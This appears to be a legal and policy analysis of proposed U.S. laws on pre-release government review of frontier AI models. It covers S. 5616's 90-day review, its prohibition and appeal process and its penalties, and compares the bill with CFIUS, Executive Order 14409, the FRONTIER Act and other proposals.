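Cantwell has not yet published legislative text, and her framework doesn't specify a baseline. An auditor confirming that a model met the standard would start from something like the last rule in the table of grades, and the laboratory trial's results would fail that rule. But if the standard measured only marginal risk, the auditor could approve a new model because its competitors were just as dangerous. The aide told Roll Call that the framework might become more than one bill. Under a Democratic majority, Cantwell could again chair the committee that received S. 5616 and took no action on it.

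## The 90-day review and the power to prohibit release

A developer that has finished the take-home test sends the Under Secretary the results and written notice that it wants to release the model. Sections 5(d) and 5(e) of the U.S. Senate bill govern what happens next, and they set several deadlines for the government but none for the developer.

### A review with dates

Suppose the bill had become law, the Office had finished its rules on time, and a company gave notice of a new model on March 2, 2026. The table shows that model going through a prohibition, a second review and an appeal. The dates of acceptance and of the company's steps are invented, and the others follow from the bill.

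| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| March 2, 2026 | The company sends its notice and test results |
| March 12 | The Under Secretary accepts the notice, which starts the 90 days |
| June 9 | Last day to complete the review |
| June 14 | Last day to tell the company the result and prohibit the release |
| July 13 | The company has improved its safeguards and asks for a re-review |
| October 10 | Last day to complete the re-review |
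| October 15 | Last day to tell the company the result |
| October 20 | After a second refusal, the company appeals to the Secretary of Commerce |
| January 18, 2027 | Last day for the Secretary to decide |

The whole process takes 322 days, or about ten and a half months. The company could instead appeal as soon as it heard about the first prohibition, and the Secretary would then have to decide by September 12.

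The bill doesn't define acceptance or limit how long it may take. The Office needs some time to check that a submission is complete, but an overworked official could leave a notice unaccepted for weeks, which would delay the start of the 90-day review.

The Under Secretary doesn't have to review a model, even after accepting the company's notice. The bill doesn't require anyone to tell the company that a review has begun, and the duty to report a result applies only if there is a review. A company that had heard nothing by mid-April might not know whether its model was being reviewed.

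In a review, the Under Secretary must apply the rubrics to the test results, decide whether the developer has done enough to prevent dangerous outputs, and check that the developer has complied with the rest of the act. The eight partner agencies take part as the Under Secretary thinks appropriate. The developer must supply any extra material the reviewers request, but the 90-day period continues while they wait, so a developer that took 40 days to answer one request would use up almost half of it.

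To prohibit a release, the Under Secretary must find that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security, and must notify the company within five days of finishing the review. Breaking the act's other rules isn't a ground for prohibition. If a company ignored the standards for protecting model weights and its model did well on the test, the Under Secretary could fine the company but probably couldn't stop the release.

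If a model fails the review, the company receives an explanation and any technical feedback the Under Secretary considers appropriate. This could be the most useful part of the process, since the developer needs to know what to fix. It would work least well for nuclear and biological risks, where the reasons may be classified. The bill does not provide for sharing classified reasons with company staff who have security clearances.

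The Under Secretary can decline to do a first review but must do a re-review, and prioritize it, if the company requests one. Companies can request any number of re-reviews, so one company could tie up the reviewers with repeated requests. The Office might then skip some first reviews, since those are optional.

The Act also has no clause lifting a prohibition after a successful re-review, and Section 9 forbids anyone to release a model that "has been prohibited". On an appeal, by contrast, the Secretary may "confirm or change" the decision. A court would almost certainly let the Under Secretary lift the prohibition after a re-review, because re-reviews would otherwise be pointless, but the sponsors should have made this power explicit.

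Appeals go to the Secretary of Commerce, who may decide them as he or she "considers appropriate" and doesn't have to apply the rubrics, consult the other agencies or give reasons. A Secretary who wanted to please the industry could allow a model's release over the objections of every weapons specialist in the Office, and the public might never learn why.

The bill doesn't mention court appeals. A company could probably still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. But judges tend to defer to the government's predictions about national security, and the case could last longer than the model's commercial life.

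A company that wanted to publish its weights might also argue that the prohibition violated the First Amendment. Whether weights count as speech is unsettled, and there are good arguments that they don't. If they do, the bill is hard to reconcile with *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship. The Court held that a censor must act within a short, fixed time and that the system must lead to a prompt decision by a judge. The bill sets fixed deadlines, although 90 days is long for this purpose, and it provides no special procedure for judicial review.

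### The presumption of approval

The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" in a press release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. That phrase would ordinarily mean the government has to justify a refusal. It often also means an application succeeds if the government doesn't answer in time.

The bill roughly meets the first part of that description. The Under Secretary "may" prohibit a dangerous model but is not required to. To do so, the Under Secretary must find that the model poses a risk and give the company an explanation.

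The bill doesn't meet the second part, because nothing in it approves a model when the government misses its deadline. Suppose the review in the example ended on July 20 instead of June 9. The five days for announcing a prohibition run from the end of the review, so the Under Secretary could announce one on July 25 and argue that it was valid. Courts have often let agencies act after a deadline when Congress attached no consequence to missing it. The company could point to the sponsors' press release, but judges give that much less weight than the text of a law.

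Section 9 bars only the release of a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. A developer that has run the test and given notice therefore doesn't seem to need even presumed approval to release its model.

A prohibition must also follow a review, which requires either a notice from the developer or a request for a re-review. If June 14 passed without a prohibition after a favorable review, and outside researchers showed in August that the model gave excellent advice on nerve agents, the Under Secretary would have no express power to reopen the case.

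### Releasing a model before the review ends

The company in the example gave notice on March 2. If it released the model on March 3, it would have done everything the bill requires before a release: run the evaluation, sent in the results and notified the Under Secretary. The bill doesn't require it to wait for an answer.

A conviction would be hard to get, because the bill defines the offense as releasing a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, and on March 3 there would be no prohibition. There are still decent arguments against this reading. The bill calls the process a "pre-deployment review" and refers throughout to a person "seeking to deploy" a model, which suggests someone who hasn't done so yet. The sponsors clearly expected developers to wait, since a 90-day review makes little sense if the model is already on sale.

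Releasing a chatbot early would be bad, but the company could still withdraw it. If the Under Secretary prohibited the model on June 14, the company would have to cut off its customers, because the bill defines "deploy" to include providing access. The public would have had the model for about three months, and some users might have done harm with it or saved its answers, but nobody outside the company could keep using it.

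If the company releases the weights openly, it can't later cut off anyone's access. A prohibition on June 14 would stop it from publishing the weights again, but copies would remain on computers around the world. The company also would not have broken section 9, since it published the weights before the prohibition. A developer that expected to fail the review would therefore have a reason to publish early. Most large companies would hesitate to do something so provocative, but a law shouldn't depend on their reluctance.

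The Secretary of Commerce could have closed this gap by regulation, because Section 8(e) lets the Secretary set timelines for that section's requirements, including the notice. A rule could have required developers to give notice at least 105 days before a release, allowing 10 days for acceptance, 90 for the review and five for the result. A company might have objected that the power to set a deadline for notice doesn't include the power to delay a release, but the rule would probably have survived. Still, the Secretary wouldn't have had to write the rule, and a later Secretary could have repealed it.

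The sponsors could have put the waiting period in the bill, as merger law does. Companies planning a large merger file with the antitrust agencies and then usually have to wait 30 days before completing it. An AI law could also vary the wait according to how reversible the release is. A developer might be allowed to offer a chatbot after 30 days but have to wait until the review ends before publishing weights. Varying the wait would have kept some of the benefit of the framework's abandoned license tiers without requiring a license.

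### Ninety days and the pace of releases

The leading developers now release a new flagship model every two or three months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. By late June, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), its latest frontier model was Fable, and by September it had Fable 5.1. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra over about the same period. If developers had to wait 105 days after giving notice, their next flagship would often be ready before the public could use the current one.

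The review wouldn't necessarily make releases less frequent, because the Office could review several models at once. Each model would come out about three and a half months later than it does now, but the time between releases would stay the same. If five developers each submitted a flagship every 75 days, the Office would receive about 24 a year and have six under review at any time. It could then assign about eight of its 50 specially hired experts to each review. That workload looks manageable if developers submit only their flagships.

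A 90-day review would hurt American companies more than its length suggests. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the best closed models are six or seven months ahead of Chinese open-weight ones, and the review would cut that lead by nearly half in the models customers could buy. American developers could still use their new models internally during the review, so their research wouldn't have to slow down.

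Delaying or prohibiting a model's release would also keep it from defenders, such as banks and hospitals, that may want to use it to find software flaws before attackers get a similar model. Under the broader reading of "deploy" in the bill, even a trial with a few of these organizations would count as a release.

Developers also update models between flagship releases, and the bill does not make clear whether an update needs a new notice. If every update needed one, a company that improved its model monthly would have three newer versions ready before the Office cleared the first. If updates were exempt, a company could submit an early, weak version and later replace it with a much stronger one.

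### The comparison with CFIUS

The sponsors described the bill's proposed reviews as "similar to CFIUS". That committee works under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, and its procedure differs from the bill's at almost every step.

| | CFIUS | S. 5616 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filing | Mostly voluntary; compulsory for some deals involving sensitive technology or foreign governments | Compulsory for every covered model |
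| Acceptance | Comments or acceptance within 10 business days, if the parties agree that the committee has jurisdiction | No deadline |
| Clock | 45-day review, then up to 45 days of investigation; 15 more in extraordinary circumstances; 15 for the President | 90 days |
| Reviews without a filing | Yes | No |
| Power to suspend during review | Yes | No |
| Negotiated conditions | Yes | No express power |
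| Who can prohibit | The President | The Under Secretary |

A full CFIUS case can take 120 days from acceptance, a month longer than the review in S. 5616, but many deals clear in the first 45 days. The parties can also file a short declaration, which the committee assesses within 30 days. The bill has no fast track, so a harmless general-purpose model and an alarming one are subject to the same 90-day review, though the Under Secretary could finish it early or skip it.

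CFIUS received 233 full notices and 109 declarations in 2023, according to its annual report to Congress, and investigated 128 of the notices. It handles these cases with decades of practice and staff from several departments. The Office would have started with perhaps a tenth as many cases, but every one would have involved new science, and it would have had no earlier decisions to follow.

Companies file voluntarily with CFIUS because clearance normally protects a deal from later action. If a deal hasn't been cleared, the committee can open a review on its own initiative, and the President can order the buyer to sell the company years after acquiring it. Under section 5(d) of the bill, by contrast, the Under Secretary may begin a first review only after receiving a notice. A company that released its model without giving notice would therefore avoid both a review and a prohibition. It would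 still face the fines and court orders that apply to any breach, but not the prison term, which applies only to releasing a prohibited model. The bill therefore treats a company that gives notice and then defies a prohibition more harshly than one that never gives notice. It should have let the Under Secretary start a review without a notice.

The lack of a power to suspend release during the review matters even more. CFIUS can halt a deal while it investigates, even though mergers are fairly reversible and the government can force a sale afterward. The bill's sponsors borrowed the timed review but left out this power, although an open release is much harder to reverse than a merger.

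CFIUS gets most of its influence from the conditions it can set. It can let a deal proceed if the companies sign an agreement, for example one that restricts who may see sensitive data. This option proved useful in Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, which President Biden prohibited in January 2025. President Trump allowed it that June, after the companies agreed to terms that included a special share giving the government a say in some decisions. An AI regulator would often want similar terms. It might accept a chatbot if the developer kept a particular filter running, or a biology tool if the developer offered it only to customers it had vetted.

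Under S. 5616, a developer could offer such promises during the review, and the Under Secretary might rely on them in deciding not to prohibit the model. But the bill has no express provision for making the promises binding. If the developer switched the filter off a month later to save money, the Under Secretary couldn't reopen the review.

CFIUS also spreads responsibility across departments with different interests. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, and only the President can prohibit a deal, which presidents have rarely done. The bill gives the decision to one official, the Under Secretary, who reports to the Secretary of Commerce. This would be quicker and make it clear who was responsible, but departments that disagreed with the Under Secretary would have no vote and no formal way to take the dispute to the President.

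### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary review. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" to get the model early.

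The 30-day period applies before release to those partners, not before public release. A developer that gave the government access on July 1 could let a group of banks and utilities use the model from July 31 and release it to everyone later. This gives defenders a head start that S. 5616 does not provide. But Mondaq points out that the order has no criteria for choosing partners, so a company left off the list has no standard for judging whether it should have been included.

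Earlier drafts of the executive order reportedly gave the government 90 days, the same period as the bill. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow product releases. Mondaq describes the shorter window as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

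Thirty days is probably enough for much of what the order covers. Testers can run a model on a simulated network many times in a month. A month would be far too short for a laboratory trial of biological risks, but the benchmark deals only with cyber capabilities. The order also improves on the bill by giving the government the model itself, so officials don't have to rely on the developer's test. And a capability benchmark can cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

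The drawback of a secret benchmark is that developers can't know in advance how a model will score on it. The Congressional Research Service sees other weaknesses in a voluntary system: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the time may be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline, but the White House didn't publish it. An official confirmed that it was final and would be discussed at a meeting with companies the next day, but didn't describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also wouldn't say when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished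 on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Most of what the public knows comes from leaks to the news site Axios. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of that reporting, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft and that the administration was also working with many more companies. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays two further details: the framework covers only closed models, and it limits use of a new model by the developer's own employees during the 30 days.

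These details are secondhand, but if they are right, the framework addresses internal use, which S. 5616 ignores, and both are weak on open release. Open models may be exempt because the strongest are Chinese and their developers are unlikely to volunteer them for review by the NSA. But the exemption also lets an American developer avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which is the riskiest way to release a dangerous model.

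The government's best-documented interventions came before the framework was finished. In June, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Foundation for American Innovation identifies the model as Fable and says OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the Anthropic shutdown lasted 19 days and the restricted stage of the GPT-5.6 release lasted two weeks. About 100 organizations had access under unpublished criteria. Because the process is secret, outsiders cannot count how many models have gone through it since August.

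Groups with very different politics have concluded that the system is not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation commentary, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* all call it, in slightly different words, a de facto licensing or preapproval regime. The June events support that conclusion about how the government treats developers. They are weaker evidence about the framework, which didn't exist yet, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory license. But a company that has seen a competitor lose access to its market for 19 days will probably think carefully before refusing a voluntary review.

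De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but asks for a fair procedure, with published triggers, a maximum period after which release is the default, written reasons, an appeal to another government authority, annual statistics, and a short list of possible outcomes that includes release with conditions. S. 5616 would have provided a published trigger, a fixed period, reasons and statistics for Congress. It did not provide for release by default, release with conditions, or an appeal outside Commerce. Even so, a developer would have had more protection under the bill than Anthropic appears to have had in June, and companies that would have opposed the bill in 2024 might now prefer something like it.

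### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. It would make reviews mandatory and, like the executive order, rely on the NSA. MeriTalk reports that Commerce would write regulations for covered models, and developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. They would also have to provide information on the model's training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

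The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend this once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead with the release if the government didn't finish the review in time.

| | S. 5616 | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
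| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking part | Compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Which models | Over 10^26 operations, with other conditions | Set by a classified cyber benchmark | Set by Commerce regulations |
| What the government gets | Test results, and more on request | Access to the model | Access to the model and information about it |
| Longest review | 90 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| If the government is late | No stated consequence | Not public | The developer may release the model |
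| Updated models | Unclear | Not public | New review after substantial modifications |

The House bill is closer to a presumption of approval than S. 5616 is, although its sponsors don't seem to use the phrase. The developer has to wait only for a limited time, and the government loses its chance to object if it misses the deadline. The recommendations also work as conditions, so the NSA could tell a developer to strengthen a filter without blocking the release.

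The most debatable part of the review process is that a developer may release its model if the government misses the deadline. This rule gives the agency a strong reason to hire enough reviewers, and it protects developers from officials who would rather delay than decide. But if the NSA had too few reviewers, a dangerous model could reach the public only because it was submitted in a busy month. Congress could address this by letting the agency ask a judge for more time if its early results were alarming. A developer could also answer questions slowly until the time ran out. Pausing the deadline while the developer owes the government an answer would prevent this.

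Even 60 days is too short for some tests. The randomized trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory took 56 days, not counting the time to recruit participants and analyze the results. The NSA would have to use quick computer tests for biology or rely on trials that the developer had already run. S. 5616 handles this better because the developer does its testing before the review period starts, and the government has 90 days just to assess that testing.

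Choosing the NSA also has drawbacks. The agency already has staff with security clearances and knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone. But it also gathers foreign intelligence by breaking into computers, so it may want to use a model's hacking ability as well as contain it. Foreign customers might also distrust a product that an American intelligence agency had examined before they could buy it. And the NSA isn't the obvious agency to assess chemical or biological weapons, for which S. 5616 would have brought in the Departments of Energy and of Health and Human Services.

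In mid-November, the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and the executive order remained the only federal framework for these reviews. The bill will lapse, as S. 5616 did, unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Gottheimer told an audience in Washington on November 17 that the next Congress could act early on the AI issues of national security and critical infrastructure.

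## Penalties, and who may order a model stopped

Section 9 of the U.S. Senate bill gives the government three ways to enforce the act. The Attorney General may sue in a federal district court for "appropriate relief", usually an order to do or stop doing something. The Under Secretary must fine anyone who violates the act or its regulations, up to $1 million a day. Anyone who knowingly releases a prohibited model faces up to ten years in prison.

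### When the prison term applies

| What a developer does | Fine or court order | Prison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the red-teaming or security standards | Yes | No |
| Releases a covered model with no test and no notice | Yes | No |
| Runs the test, gives notice and releases the model before the review ends | Probably not | No |
| Knowingly releases a model after a prohibition | Yes | Up to ten years |

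Releasing a model without notice is a civil matter, however dangerous the model is, because no one has yet prohibited its release. The Attorney General could limit the damage by asking a judge to order the company to withdraw a chatbot until it had run the test and given notice. The Under Secretary could then open a review. But a judge can't recall weights once they are published. The sponsors could have closed this gap by making it a crime to knowingly release a covered model without notice.

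It's also unclear who would go to prison. Only a developer can "deploy" a model under the bill, and the developer of a frontier model is usually a company. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular executive or engineer had released the model, or rely on the general federal law against aiding a crime. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House bill that grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's draft, is better on this point. In the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, anyone who "willfully directs, induces, or procures" a violation of an order to stop a model faces up to ten years in prison, so an executive who directed the violation is clearly liable.

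The House bill also extends such an order to altered copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Under S. 5616, a company could fine-tune a prohibited model, give it a new name and argue that nobody had prohibited the new version.

Some later proposals are harsher. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence provides for up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would cover certain people who break the law recklessly, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove they knew they were breaking it. Companies could also forfeit assets connected with a violation.

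### The size of the fine

The bill's maximum fine of $1 million a day is less than 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. Suppose such a company expects a new model to fail the review and releases it without notice. If the model raises revenue by 5 percent, the company takes in an extra $5.5 million a day and pays at most $1 million a day in fines. The prison term doesn't apply. Even with the cost of running the model, the fine alone probably wouldn't deter the company, which would have more to fear from a court order.

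The same fine could ruin a small firm. Suppose a five-person firm with revenue of $2 million a year fine-tunes an open model above the compute threshold, which makes the firm a developer under the bill. Two days of maximum fines would equal its annual revenue. The bill sets no minimum, so the Under Secretary could charge far less. But the bill lists no factors for choosing the amount, such as the firm's size or the seriousness of the breach, and the words "shall issue a fine" seem to rule out giving only a warning for a first mistake.

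Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares the maximum fines for a breach that lasts 30 days.

| | Company with $40 billion a year | Firm with $2 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S. 5616 | $30 million (0.075% of annual revenue) | $30 million (15 times annual revenue) |
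| FRONTIER Act, for defying an order to stop a model | $300 million (0.75%) | $300 million (150 times) |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion (3%) | €15 million (more than 7 times) |

The total fine under S. 5616 grows each day, while the EU ceiling doesn't depend on how long a breach lasts, so the comparison changes for longer breaches. A year of maximum fines under the bill comes to $365 million, which equals the EU's 3 percent ceiling for a company with $12.2 billion in revenue. For a breach of that length, the bill would be harsher than the EU on companies with less revenue and more lenient on those with more. This is strange because the bill's sponsors wanted to avoid barring new entrants.

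The bill also has the Under Secretary impose the fine without going to court, which may be unconstitutional. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, decided about six months before Romney introduced the bill, the Supreme Court held that a defendant had a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission sought civil penalties for fraud. A fined developer would probably claim the same right. The government could answer that fraud is an old common-law wrong, whereas the duty to test an AI model would be a new one created by Congress. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the problem by having the Attorney General sue to collect its fines.

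### Asking a judge first

Under S. 5616, the Commerce Department makes the whole decision. The Under Secretary can prohibit a model's release, and the Secretary of Commerce hears the appeal. The bill has no special provision for the courts.

Anthropic has proposed nearly the opposite in a draft bill that it was circulating in Congress, Politico reported in October 2026. Under the draft, according to Business Today, Commerce could not stop a model itself and would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend it. No other agency could stop a model either. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

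Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would look for such dangers and have to report any they found within 72 hours. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. Small firms would probably not be covered, because the policy framework behind the draft applies only to developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

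The standard in Anthropic's draft would be hard to meet before a model is released. Suppose tests show that a model could guide a trained chemist through making a nerve agent. Under S. 5616, the Under Secretary could prohibit the model. Under the draft, Commerce would lose because chemical weapons aren't on the list. If the model helped with a pathogen instead, Commerce would still have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, even if it knew of nobody planning an attack. The draft is broader than S. 5616 only in that it covers loss of control.

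The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* relays reporters' observation that these thresholds are high and that a company the bill would regulate wrote them. Anthropic called its policies "sensible". Its self-interest is a reason to read the draft carefully, but Anthropic didn't invent the figures, which resemble those in California's SB 53 and are also used in the FRONTIER Act.

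### Blocking first, with a challenge afterward

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The developer could then challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays this from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

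Their bill would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty of care adapts to new dangers more easily than a written standard does, but the developer has to choose its own precautions first and guess what a court or an official will later call reasonable.

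Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected to that kind of arrangement in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards. S. 5616 would have met that demand, but not their request for independent evaluations before companies use models internally.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The June discussion draft did not include this power. The Secretary could also restrict only certain users or require a particular safeguard, an option S. 5616 lacks.

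Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 1, 2027. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by April 10 and bears the burden of justifying the order. The order lapses by April 15 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

Courts can review a final order, but before then they can hear only constitutional claims. A Secretary could therefore shut down a model for 45 days and let the provisional order lapse without having to defend the evidence to a judge, although the bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts. S. 5616 might get a developer into court sooner, because a prohibition would probably count as a final decision that the developer could challenge immediately under general administrative law.

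| | S. 5616 | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who stops the model | Under Secretary | Commerce Secretary | The government, details unsettled | A judge, at Commerce's request |
| Grounds | Insufficiently mitigated CBRN or cyber risk to national security | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Model judged unsafe | Foreseeable and imminent danger on a similar scale |
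| Courts | No special provision | Review after a final order | Challenge by the developer | Decide before the model stops |

### The case for speed

An official can sign an order in an afternoon, but government lawyers need time to prepare a case and explain the science to a judge. Some of the evidence may be classified. Under Anthropic's draft, customers can keep using the model until the judge rules, and the developer can publish its weights, which nobody can then recall.

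Export-control restrictions already led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026, according to The News International. The government can impose such restrictions without first persuading a judge.

The argument for speed is weaker for S. 5616 than for the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary has 90 days to review an unreleased model, and a court could hear an urgent case in that time. Speed matters most when a model is already on sale or in use inside the company, which is when the Under Secretary has the least power. In an emergency, a federal judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even before hearing from the other side. A law like Anthropic's could rely on such orders if it expressly allowed them on preliminary evidence.

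Merger law offers another way to involve a judge while still letting the government delay a model's release. The antitrust agencies generally have to ask a court to block a merger, but they can use the 30-day waiting period to decide whether to sue. An AI law could require a similar wait before release and leave the final decision to a judge.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would allow intervention much later. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. There would be little doubt about the danger by then, but a shutdown would prevent less of the harm.

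### The case for outside checks

In 2024, the fear that an administration would use AI regulation to punish a company was hypothetical. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to drop its limits on the military's use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both measures, finding that they appeared "designed to punish Anthropic" and were probably unlawful, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*.

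The courts have not all agreed. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic lost an early request in a parallel case in the D.C. Circuit, and that the administration was appealing Lin's order. Parloff (2026) reports in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that Lin held a hearing on July 30 on whether to decide her case without a trial.

That dispute was about government contracts. A power to prohibit releases could do a company more harm, because it could keep the company's next product from every customer. An improper motive would also be easier to hide. Lin could point to officials' public insults and to a department record that complained of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press". An Under Secretary with the same motive could cite a low score on a partly classified test, and judges usually defer to such assessments. The rubrics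 and the required explanation in S. 5616 would make a pretext harder to create, but the Secretary of Commerce could uphold the prohibition without using either.

S. 5616 also leaves the government's other powers in place, so officials who lost under its procedure could still turn to export controls. The FRONTIER Act would bar anyone in the federal government, including the President, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the act's own procedure. This is a useful limit, though an administration could try to avoid it by giving a different reason for the restriction.

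Political misuse can also mean leniency. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An Under Secretary whom Trump could dismiss might therefore never prohibit anything. Commerce's neutrality is also in question. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions on Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. The inquiry has not established that they did, and the department says it followed proper procedure in the case.

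Courts can do little about leniency, because a company has no reason to sue over a decision in its favor. Making the decisions public would help more. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish the reasons for lifting an order, with redactions, and to notify Congress within seven days. S. 5616 requires annual statistics on the Under Secretary's reviews but not on appeals, so a Secretary could overturn every prohibition without this appearing in the statistics.
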